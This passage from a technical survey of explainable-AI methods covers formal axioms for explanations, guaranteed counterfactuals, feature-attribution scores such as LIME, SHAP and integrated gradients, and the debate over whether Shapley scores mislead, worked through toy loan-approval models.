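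| Strong validity | Every input with the explanation's values has another prediction |
| Weak validity | Giving the instance the explanation's values changes its prediction |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible to satisfy, and all seven include success, which requires a method to always return an explanation. A method that never returns anything trivially satisfies the other eight axioms, so the result shows what a designer must give up to guarantee an explanation.

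Two of the conflicts follow directly from the definitions. Success, non-triviality, feasibility and novelty conflict because a value can't be both present in the instance and absent from it. Success, feasibility and weak validity conflict because giving the instance values it already has changes nothing.

The other five arise because some models leave no suitable explanation:

- **Success, non-triviality and coreness** conflict when the inputs with a given prediction share no value.
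- **Success, non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility** conflict when two instances with the same prediction have no values in common.
- **Success, non-triviality, equivalence and novelty** conflict for the model "x1 equals x2". The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) have the same prediction and between them contain every possible value, so no value is new to both.
- **Success, novelty and strong validity** conflict in example B, where the model is "not x1, or x2" and the instance is (1,1). Only x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 together guarantee a failed check, and x1 = 1 is not new.
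- **Success, feasibility and sceptical validity** can conflict when a feature has three or more values. Amgoud and Cooper's example is a model that suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading on a freezing day. It still suggests the cinema if the day is mild, if the friend likes climbing, or if the day is mild and the friend likes skiing. Whichever features one chooses, some change to them therefore leaves the suggestion the same.

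They also prove that particular sets of axioms correspond to five types of explanation. *Necessary reasons* are present values whose absence would change the prediction. *Sufficient reasons* are values that would lead to a different prediction, which is nearly the opposite of what "sufficient reason" meant in the previous section.

| Type | Defining axioms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, non-triviality | A: no collateral, which is true of everyone the model refuses |
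| Sceptical necessary | Feasibility, sceptical validity | A: the earlier default and low income, since changing both reverses this refusal |
| Global sufficient | Strong validity | B: self-employed with no accounts filed, which always fails the check |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, strong validity | A: no earlier default and a higher income, which always lead to a loan |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, weak validity | B: no accounts filed, which reverses this result but would not affect someone who is not self-employed |

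Nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons, the type with the weakest guarantee, and differ mainly in how they rank them, for example by distance. Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are more concise. This is plausible for features with a few categories but not for exact amounts. Income would be a sceptical necessary reason for a refusal only if every other income reversed the refusal, including one that was £1 lower.

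### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

A counterfactual is a single point, so it doesn't guarantee the new prediction for an applicant who makes the suggested change but also differs in some other way. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) addresses this with a *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*. It consists of a contrastive explanation, a *witness* (an altered input that changes only the features in the contrastive explanation and receives a different prediction) and a *support* (a set of features that must keep their present values). The new prediction then holds whatever values the remaining features take.

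In example A, the contrastive explanation {2,3} with the witness (1,0,0,1) has an empty support, because an applicant with no earlier default and a higher income gets the loan regardless of collateral and debts. In example B, the contrastive explanation {2} with the witness (1,0) has the support {1}, because removing the accounts guarantees a failed check only if the applicant remains self-employed. Feature 1 therefore appears in this explanation's support even though it is irrelevant to the original prediction.

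The method first finds a contrastive explanation and a witness, then computes an abductive explanation of the witness's prediction. The abductive explanation must include all the changed features, since otherwise a smaller change would have been enough to change the prediction. Its other features form the support.

The paper also formalizes an older idea from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, that "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. An explanation in this sense lists every nearest input with a different prediction. Making this list exceeded a five-minute limit for 428 of the 3,755 tree-model predictions tested, and one completed list had 17,697 entries. The conjunctive method finished every time, for both tree models and small neural networks, and changed about two features on average.

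The guarantee was stronger for the tree models than for the neural networks. For the tree models, 58.3% of the features on average could take any value without affecting the new prediction. For the neural networks, the figure was only 17.4%, and 21.8% of the explanations covered nothing beyond the witness. Choosing better witnesses raised the first figure to 22.2% and lowered the second to 11.8%, but most features still had to stay fixed.

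Ignatiev and colleagues also computed abductive explanations for the points that DiCE, a popular counterfactual method, suggested. For 22.6% of these points on the tree models, the abductive explanation omitted at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so that change was unnecessary.

### Whether a counterfactual answers "why"

The main argument for counterfactuals as the natural answer to "why" comes from research on how people explain things. Tim Miller surveyed this research and holds that people ask why one event happened instead of another. Amgoud and Cooper cite work by Ruth Byrne suggesting that people affected by a decision often prefer to hear how they could get a better outcome. A counterfactual also requires no knowledge of how the model works.

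In Example A, the nearest counterfactual, (0,1,1,1), shows the applicant that collateral would have reversed the refusal, but it leaves out the earlier default, the income and the debts. The bank lends without collateral to applicants who have no earlier default and either a higher income or lower debts, yet the counterfactual would be the same if the bank refused everyone without collateral. An applicant with nothing to offer as collateral would want to know about this other way to get a loan, whether or not they could act on it and whether or not changing one fact would cause another to change.

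Showing all the contrastive explanations would solve this problem because, by the duality, they determine all the abductive ones. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals, but whoever selects them can still omit something important, by accident or on purpose. They also warn against treating an unchanged feature as irrelevant. In their law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race, while those for white students did not. The same network made all the predictions, so a white student who saw only their own counterfactual would have had no sign that it used race.

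## Scores that rank features by importance

The refused applicant may also ask how much each fact counted. A *feature attribution* assigns each feature a number, so missing collateral can be ranked above an earlier default. The ranking depends on what "counted" means, which could be how much the output would change without the feature, how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly, or how much the feature adds on average as someone learns the facts one by one.

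### Removing a feature or changing it slightly

*Occlusion* resets one feature to a neutral value, the *baseline*, and measures how far the output falls. In an image, it covers one patch at a time with a grey square. If f is the model, v the instance and r the baseline, the score of feature i is

f(v) − f(v with feature i set to r_i).

The bank from the previous section subtracts an applicant's debts from twice their income and grants a loan at 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20, in thousands of pounds, gets 40 and is refused. With a baseline of zero, income scores 60 and debts −20. If the baseline is an average applicant with, say, an income of 40 and debts of 15, income scores −20 and debts −5. Both answers are correct, because the applicant's income adds 60 points compared with having none but lowers the total by 20 compared with the average. A refused applicant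 would learn more from the second answer, since the first makes the income look like a strength.

A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes slightly. In this model, the gradient is 2 for income and −1 for debts. It requires no baseline, but it doesn't account for how large the applicant's income and debts are. Some methods therefore multiply the gradient by the feature's value, which again gives 60 and −20 for this model.

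Gradients can also miss important features. Suppose a risk score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as debts grow to £10,000, and stays at 1 above that. For someone with debts of £20,000 the gradient is zero, although the score depends on nothing else. *Integrated gradients* avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the instance. Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, writes the score of feature i as

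(v_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z_i (r + α(v − r)) dα.

Along the line from zero debts to the instance, the slope is 1 per £10,000 for the first half and zero for the second, so it averages 1/2 per £10,000. Multiplying by the distance of £20,000 gives 1, the whole risk score. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the outputs for the instance and the baseline.

### Fitting a simple model near the instance

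LIME, an earlier method by the inventors of anchors, makes many copies of the instance with random features removed and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe this as choosing a_0, a_1, …, a_d to minimize

Σ_S π(S) × (a_0 + Σ_{i in S} a_i − u(S))² + Ω(a).

Here S is the set of features that remain, and u(S) is the output when only those features are present. The function u is a *value function*, meaning that it assigns a number to every set of features. The weight π(S) is larger for copies closer to the instance, and the penalty Ω is larger for explanations with many non-zero scores.

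With tabular data, LIME replaces a removed feature with a different value, so a yes-or-no feature flips. In example A, the model is "x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4))" and the instance is (1,1,1,1), so removing a feature means setting it to 0. Occlusion then gives (1,0,0,0), because x1 is the only feature whose removal reverses the refusal on its own. Without the penalty, LIME's scores depend on the weights.

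| Weight of each copy | Scores for x1 to x4 |
|---|---|
| The same for all sixteen | (5, 3, 1, 1)/8 |
| Halved for each removed feature | (22, 10, 4, 4)/27 |
| Close to zero if any feature is missing | Close to (1, 0, 0, 0) |

With these weights, a feature's score is the probability that it decides the outcome when each other feature is present with a fixed probability, which is 1/2 in the first row and 2/3 in the second. Missing collateral decides the outcome if the earlier default is present, or if the default is absent but low income and high debts are both present. Its score in the second row is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 22/27. The user's choice of weights determines whether the earlier default looks more than half as important as missing collateral or not important at all.

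### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For a model, the features are the members and u(S) is what the group S produces. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and record how much u changes when feature i joins. The *Shapley value* of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_{S without i} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)].

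Here d is the number of features, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized this approach in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. A *SHAP score* is a Shapley value for a value function built from model outputs.

If missing features are 0 in example A, u(S) is 1 when S contains {1,2} or {1,3,4}, and 0 otherwise. In each of the 24 orders, exactly one feature switches u from 0 to 1. For instance, x2 makes the switch in the order x3, x1, x2, x4. Feature x1 makes the switch in 14 orders, x2 in six, and x3 and x4 in two each, so the scores are (7,3,1,1)/12.

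SHAP tools more often average over the missing features than set them to 0. With averaging, u(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their present values and the others vary.

| Features already present | u without x1 | u with x1 | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/16 | 5/8 | 5/16 | 1/4 |
| {2} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| {3} | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/12 |
| {4} | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/12 |
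| {2,3} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| {2,4} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| {3,4} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| {2,3,4} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives 83/192. The same calculation for the other features gives 27/192, 11/192 and 11/192, so the scores are about 0.43, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.06.

Occlusion's scores of (1,0,0,0) mean that changing the collateral alone would have reversed the refusal, and changing any other single fact would not. The earlier default scores zero only because low income and high debts together would have the same effect, so a zero does not mean that a fact is harmless. The scores (7,3,1,1)/12 are measured from someone who has none of the four problems and gets the loan, so they add up to the whole change from 0 to 1. The scores (83,27,11,11)/192 are measured from a random applicant, whom the model refuses with probability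 5/16, so they add up to the remaining 11/16.

Shapley's argument for this way of dividing was that it alone satisfies four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the difference between u with all features and u with none.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- *Additivity*: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of their scores.

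LIME's equally weighted scores in example A, (5,3,1,1)/8, violate efficiency because they add up to 10/8, although the output rises only from 0 to 1. Additivity is less obviously desirable, but it is convenient for a model that averages many decision trees, because averaging the trees' scores gives the model's scores.

The four conditions determine the scores only after someone has chosen u, so both sets of Shapley values above satisfy them. One could also set u(S) to 1 if S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise, and the scores would then be derived from abductive explanations.

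An exact calculation also needs u for every set of features, and 30 features form more than a billion sets. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, uses a sample of these sets. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid going through every set.

### Averaging over correlated features

The features in example A are independent, so knowing one says nothing about the others. When features are correlated, there are two ways to average over the missing ones. *Marginal* averaging draws their values from the whole population. *Conditional* averaging draws them only from people who share the features already present:

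marginal: u(S) = E[f(v_S, X_rest)]; conditional: u(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = v_S].

Here X is a random applicant and X_rest is the part of X outside S. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model that returns its first feature and ignores the second. Suppose this model refuses everyone with a low income and ignores high debts. Half of all applicants have a low income, half have high debts, and the two features agree for 90% of applicants. For an applicant with both, the values are:

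| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| u with no features | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| u with low income only | 1 | 1 |
| u with high debts only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| u with both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of low income** | **0.5** | **0.3** |
| **Score of high debts** | **0** | **0.2** |

The conditional scores give 0.2 to a feature that the model never uses. This doesn't violate the dummy condition, which applies to u, not f. Learning that someone has high debts raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because high debts suggest a low income.

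The main argument for marginal averaging is that a feature the model doesn't use always gets a score of zero. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports a causal justification by Janzing and colleagues, who interpret the scores as effects of interventions on the model's inputs. Income and debts may be connected in the world, but anyone running the model can change one input without changing the other.

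The main objection to marginal averaging is that it includes combinations of features that no real person has. Suppose low income and high debts always occur together. Then the rules "refuse if income is low" and "refuse if income is low and debts are high" treat every real applicant identically. For an applicant with both features, the marginal scores are (0.5, 0) under the first rule and (0.25, 0.25) under the second, while the conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25) under both. The marginal scores therefore depend on a difference between the rules that affects no current applicant. An auditor who expects the population to change would want to know about that difference. But a trained model has seen no applicants with only one of the two features, so the marginal scores may depend on accidents of training.

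Covert and colleagues argue for conditional averaging from the laws of probability. Many models estimate the probability of an outcome given all the features. If u(S) is meant to be that probability given only some of the features, it must be the conditional average. Marginal averages can contradict each other. In the second rule above, when the features always agree, marginal averaging gives a refusal probability of 0.5 for applicants with a low income and 0 for everyone else. Half of the applicants have a low income, so the overall probability should be 0.25, but u with no features is 0.5. This argument is persuasive only if u(S) is read as a prediction from partial information. Someone who wants to know how the model responds to its inputs does not need u(S) to behave like a probability.

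In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) show how much conditional averaging can spread importance among correlated features. For a linear model β1x1 + β2x2 with normally distributed features, adding x1 alone changes the marginal average by β1(x1 − μ1), where μ1 is the mean of x1. The conditional average changes by that amount plus β2(x1 − μ1) × Cov(x1, x2)/Var(x1), because x1 also carries information about x2. They also tested a model with four features, one of which had no effect on the target. When every pair had a correlation of 0.9, conditional averaging gave all four features about the same effect when each was added alone.

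Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. Keeping only the people in the dataset who match the instance on S may leave no one if S includes many features or exact amounts. Covert and colleagues list substitutes, such as assuming a normal distribution or training a second model to predict the output from incomplete inputs. The errors in these estimates carry over into the scores.

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of widely used SHAP tools use marginal averages by default. Marginal averages suit an applicant who wants to change the decision, as with Chen and colleagues' loan data.

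The choice of Shapley score also affects how confident people feel about a decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, compared eight kinds of Shapley score in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants. No kind reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, conditional scores raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while marginal scores had no clear effect. Raising confidence without reliably improving accuracy is a reason for caution about conditional scores in this setting.

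### Three choices behind 26 methods

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all compare a model's behaviour with and without certain features. Covert and colleagues show that 26 existing methods do this and differ in only three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarize the results. Some examples:

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
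| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Remove each feature alone |
| LIME for images | Set to a default value | One prediction | Fit a linear model |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal average | One prediction | Shapley value |
| PredDiff | Conditional average | One prediction | Remove each feature alone |
| Permutation test | Marginal average | Error over a dataset | Remove each feature alone |
| SAGE | Conditional average | Error over a dataset | Shapley value |

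Because the choices are independent, a designer can combine them freely. Covert and colleagues tried more than 60 new combinations. The table also makes the methods easier to compare. For example, it shows that KernelSHAP and SAGE differ both in how they remove features and in what they measure, so a difference between their results could come from either.

The signs of the scores can depend on which behaviour is measured. Suppose the refused applicant in example A would have repaid the loan. A method that explains the prediction gives (83,27,11,11)/192. A method that explains the prediction's accuracy, measured by absolute error, gives the same numbers with minus signs, because each fact pushed the model further towards a wrong answer. A developer looking for the cause of a mistake needs the negative scores, but an applicant could easily misread them.

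Covert and colleagues also prove that LIME's fit, without its penalty, can reproduce several other summaries with suitable weights π. Using only the full set and the sets missing one feature gives occlusion. Equal weights for all sets give the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a feature's contributions over all sets instead of all orders. The weights

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d,|S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)],

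where C(d,|S|) is the number of sets of that size, give the Shapley value. With four features, this is 1/4 for sets of one or three features and 1/8 for sets of two. It is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the linear model must match those two exactly. KernelSHAP relies on this result to estimate Shapley values by regression.

Some of the 26 methods return a set of features instead of scores. One searches for the smallest S for which u(S) reaches a threshold. If u(S) is the probability of keeping the original prediction when the features in S are fixed, that set is a smallest δ-sufficient reason, as defined earlier. Scores and sufficient sets can therefore summarize the same value function.

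Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value among the summaries because removing one feature at a time can give near-zero scores to a group of features that matter together. The earlier default in example A shows the same problem. Their preference is reasonable for someone who wants to divide a prediction among its features, but occlusion's (1,0,0,0) is the better answer for an applicant who can change only one thing. The framework also leaves out gradient-based methods, which never remove a feature.

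### Explanations as local approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) use LIME's idea of approximation to describe both kinds of method. In their framework, an explanation is a simple model g that imitates f on inputs near the instance. Each method is defined by its *neighbourhood*, which is how it generates those inputs, and its *loss*, which is how it measures the mismatch between g and f. They fit eight methods into this framework, all with a linear g.

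| Method | Neighbourhood | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random features removed, with more weight near the instance | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Changes in output |
| C-LIME | Random noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Gradients |
| Gradients | Noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
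| Integrated gradients | Instance multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Instance multiplied by a number close to 1 | Gradients |

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so fitting one to f's gradients means finding the single vector closest to all of them. With squared error, that vector is their average. SmoothGrad is this average over noisy copies of the instance. Scaling the instance instead of adding noise gives integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

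No linear model can imitate a curved function everywhere, and Han and colleagues make this precise with their *no-free-lunch theorem*. Let f be the model being explained, G the class of simple models used to explain it, and d(f, G) the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any model in G can achieve. However well an explanation g from G fits f in one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

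To prove it, take the input on which g does worst, and let the second neighbourhood be the straight line from the instance to that input. The largest loss on the line is at least g's loss at that input. Since g is in G, that loss is at least d(f, G) by definition.

For example, let f(z) = z² for z between −1 and 1. Near z = 0.5, the line z − 0.25 is an accurate explanation, with an error of at most 0.01 between 0.4 and 0.6. But its error at z = −1 is 2.25. Every straight line has an error of at least 0.5 somewhere in this range.

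The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood needs only one input where the explanation approximates f poorly, and that input may be so far from the instance that no user would care. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. It does show that calling an explanation "the best" makes no sense without naming a neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing among methods by testing whether the explanation recovers the coefficients of f when f is linear. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass when features are continuous. For the bank that subtracts debts from twice the income, they return 2 and −1. The other five fail because they return the coefficients multiplied by the applicant's values, 60 and −20. The test is fair for someone who wants to know what another £1,000 of income would do, but wrong for someone who wants to know how the present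 income contributed to the total.

They also checked rankings on models trained on life-expectancy and home-loan data. For 100 inputs at a time, they altered the features each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, since a good ranking should put features with little effect at the bottom. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero. Gradients and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added. Such a test therefore favours methods that use the same kind of change as the test.

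### Newer unifications

Fumagalli and colleagues combine Shapley values with *functional ANOVA*, a statistical technique that splits a function into effects of single features and of groups. When missing features are 0, example A splits into

x1x2 + x1x3x4 − x1x2x3x4.

The first two terms correspond to the two abductive explanations, {1,2} and {1,3,4}. The last term corrects for counting the refusal twice when all four facts are present. A feature's *pure* effect is the term that contains only that feature, if there is one. Its *full* effect is the sum of all the terms that contain it. Its *partial* effect, which is the Shapley value, splits each of those terms equally among the features in it and adds up the feature's shares. For x2, the full effect is 1 − 1 = 0 and the partial effect is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

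| Effect | Missing features set to 0 | Missing features averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 3, 1, 1)/16 |
| Partial | (7, 3, 1, 1)/12 | (83, 27, 11, 11)/192 |
| Full | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1/2, 0, 0, 0) |

All six answers thus depend on how a method fills in missing features and how much of each joint effect it credits to a single feature. Separating a feature's pure effect from its joint effects also shows information that a single score leaves out. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's positive rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value, because its combination with "bad" and "enjoyable" had a positive effect. The framework also covers global explanations, but it covers LIME only in part and does not cover counterfactuals.

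*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows more generally that, under mild conditions, any score based on removing features depends only on the choice of model behaviour, the way it is split into effects and the coefficients used to add those effects up. This holds even for methods whose designers never connected them with game theory.

Other work connects Shapley values with integrated gradients. The table for example A gives outputs only for zeros and ones, but the formula above also works for values in between. The formula's gradient at (1,1,1,1) is (1,0,0,0), which matches the occlusion scores, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero are (7,3,1,1)/12, which match the Shapley values. Replacing x1 with its square leaves the table and the Shapley values unchanged, but integrated gradients become (46,8,3,3)/60. Integrated gradients therefore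 depend on the model's outputs between the baseline and the instance, while these Shapley values use only inputs that take each feature's value from one or the other.

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, treat this difference as a matter of degree. They divide each feature's change from one input to another into small steps, treat every step as a separate player, and add up the players' Shapley values for each feature. One step per feature gives the ordinary Shapley value, and the scores approach integrated gradients as the number of steps grows. On a German credit dataset, taking the intermediate values into account changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. Intermediate values make sense for income, which can rise gradually, but not for an earlier default, because an applicant either has defaulted or hasn't.

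Fanale offers a still broader formula, in which a score is a weighted average of a feature's contributions over sets, points on a path, or both. It covers SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, but not standard Grad-CAM, a popular method for images that replaces negative values with zero. The formula is too general to help much in choosing the weights. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind published scores, including the value function and the baseline. The bank applicant's income scored 60 with one baseline and −20 with another, so a chart that omits the baseline could mislead even a careful reader.

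*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison beyond input features. The same techniques can assign credit for an output to training examples or to parts of a neural network.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Parts of a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one and measure the effect | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
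| Average over many sets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Gradient × input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The same weaknesses carry over to scores for training examples. If a training set contains two copies of a case, removing one may change almost nothing, so leave-one-out retraining can give both copies a score near zero even when they matter together. Occlusion treats the earlier default in example A the same way. However, removing a training example has a clearer meaning than removing an input feature, because a developer can train the model without the example, whereas most models need a value for every feature. The disadvantage is that each removal requires retraining the model.

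## Whether Shapley scores mislead: the dispute with logical explanations

Scores and sufficient sets can differ on which features matter. In example B, the paperwork check "not x1, or x2", the applicant is self-employed (x1 = 1) and has filed accounts (x2 = 1). Self-employment is irrelevant to this result, yet averaging over missing features gives it a SHAP score of −1/8. João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé regard such scores as errors and have argued since 2023 that SHAP scores mislead people. In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues called for the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP to be reassessed.

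Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, made the argument first. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, gave a shorter version, which later appeared in revised form in *Communications of the ACM*. It runs as follows:

1. A feature's score should be zero exactly when the feature has no influence on the prediction.
2. A feature influences the prediction exactly when it is relevant, meaning that it occurs in at least one abductive explanation.
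3. For some models, SHAP gives irrelevant features a non-zero score or relevant features a score of zero.
4. SHAP scores can therefore mislead people about which features matter.

Huang and Marques-Silva support the second premise with Occam's razor. If a set of features guarantees the prediction, it still does so after we remove an irrelevant feature, so there is no reason to mention that feature. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they add that reversing a prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature, which follows from the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations.

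### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) prove the third premise arithmetically in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, using a tree that has two features and returns a number. The output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, the output is −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. The instance to be explained is (1,1). Holding x1 at 1 guarantees the output of 1, but holding x2 at 1 does not, so {1} is the only abductive explanation and feature 2 is irrelevant.

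| Features held | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| {1} | 1 |
| {2} | 5/4 |
| {1,2} | 1 |

With two features there are two orders, each with weight 1/2. The scores are

feature 1: ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0,

feature 2: ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4.

The feature that settles the output by itself gets nothing, and the other feature gets all the credit.

Let a and b be the outputs at (0,0) and (0,1). The scores are then (4 − a − 3b)/8 and (b − a)/8. The first score is exactly zero only if a + 3b = 4, which requires carefully chosen numbers, but the features can be ranked in the wrong order without such precision. Changing b from 1.5 to 1.4, for example, gives scores of about 0.04 and 0.24, so the irrelevant feature still scores much higher.

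*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) says the averaging is the cause. The numbers a and b describe only inputs with x1 = 0, yet they determine both scores at an instance with x1 = 1. Changing a and b could produce almost any scores, while the abductive explanation would stay {1} as long as neither number was 1.

The problem also occurs in models without the tree's sudden jumps. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), by the same three researchers, extends the result to Lipschitz-continuous models, in which the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. In their example, the relevant feature again scores zero and the irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no features.

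The problem also occurs in models not built as counterexamples. Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact scores for two published decision trees and ranked the features by absolute score. In a medical tree with nine features, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs, or 19.7%. In a tree that predicts whether fruit is ripe, the share was 16.8%. In decision diagrams built from five datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the instances tested.

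For one patient in the medical tree, age plus either the absence of vomiting or a rural home was enough for the prediction. Vomiting and home each had a Shapley score of 0.04. The absence of petechiae, small spots under the skin, was irrelevant but scored −0.14. These calculations treat all combinations of feature values as equally likely, so the percentages do not show how often real patients would be affected.

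### What the scores measure instead

The −1/8 in example B has a clear meaning. It is the average of two changes in the applicant's chance of passing the check on learning that the applicant is self-employed. If neither fact is known beforehand, the chance falls from 3/4 to 1/2, a change of −1/4. If the accounts are already known to be on file, the chance doesn't change.

The score correctly reflects the model's behaviour, since half of self-employed applicants fail the check and nobody else does. An auditor would want to know this. But the score would be the wrong answer for an applicant who asks whether self-employment affected this particular result, because it did not.

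x1's zero score in the regression tree is harder to defend. Fixing x1 raises the expected output by 1/4 when x2 is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 when x2 is known, so the two effects cancel. But changing x1 alone would move the output from 1 to 3/2, so it is wrong to read the zero as "no effect" on almost any understanding of "effect". Averaging the absolute values of the shifts would give both features 1/4. The cancellation is a drawback of Shapley's efficiency condition, which fixes the sum of the signed scores.

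The first premise is also too strong. If a score had to be zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant, occlusion would fail along with SHAP. In example A, all four features are relevant, but occlusion gives three of them a score of zero, which is the right answer for an applicant who can change only one fact.

Relevance also has weaknesses as a standard. Like abductive explanations, it depends on inputs that may never occur and, for numerical outputs, on the chosen tolerance. If changes of up to 0.5 do not count in the regression tree, holding x2 at 1 is also enough, and feature 2 becomes relevant. Létoffé and colleagues (2024) give 0.5 as their tolerance, apparently by mistake, since they treat feature 2 as irrelevant. Their result holds for any smaller tolerance.

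Some of the counterexamples come from explaining the wrong output. When a model's classes are labelled with numbers, averaging the labels makes little sense. Létoffé and colleagues (2024) took six small decision trees of this kind and replaced each with a function that returns 1 if the predicted class stays the same and 0 otherwise. With the original labels, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 instances. With the replacements, it never did. The same change gives the regression tree the scores (1/2, 0), ranking the right feature first. It does not help in example B, where the output is already 0 or 1.

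### Objections and replies

Huang and Marques-Silva list several objections, some of which readers had raised against their earlier papers. The most important is that SHAP and relevance may measure different things, so a disagreement between them would not show a fault in either. They reply that they cannot see what a score could mean if it is largest for a feature that plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction. They also quote Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, whose 2010 paper helped introduce Shapley values to the field and who promised a contribution of zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction".

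The reply succeeds against that promise, because most readers would take "no influence" to cover self-employment in example B. It fails against someone who describes the score exactly, as a change in the expected output averaged over orders. The dispute is then about what users think the score means. Létoffé and colleagues (2024) *define* a misleading score as one that does not respect relevance, so their proofs establish that SHAP misleads in this technical sense. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether it leads them to wrong conclusions.

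Another objection is that the critics chose the wrong version of SHAP and replacing missing features with a baseline would avoid the problem. Huang and Marques-Silva report that baselines did worse in their first experiments. A baseline of zero also does worse in the small examples. It gives scores of (−1/2, 1/2) in example B and (1/2, 1) in the regression tree, so the irrelevant feature gets more weight than before in both.

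Critics of SHAP respond to the complaint that their examples are artificial by arguing that a single counterexample refutes a theory. One counterexample does refute the claim that SHAP always respects relevance, but it does not settle how far a practitioner should distrust SHAP on a given model. The percentages from published trees are better evidence for that.

Defenders of SHAP also point to its record. Létoffé and colleagues (2026) quote researchers who justify using it by its "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries published in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Citations are weak evidence, but a score that has helped scientists find real effects has passed some kind of test, even if that test is unrelated to sufficient sets.

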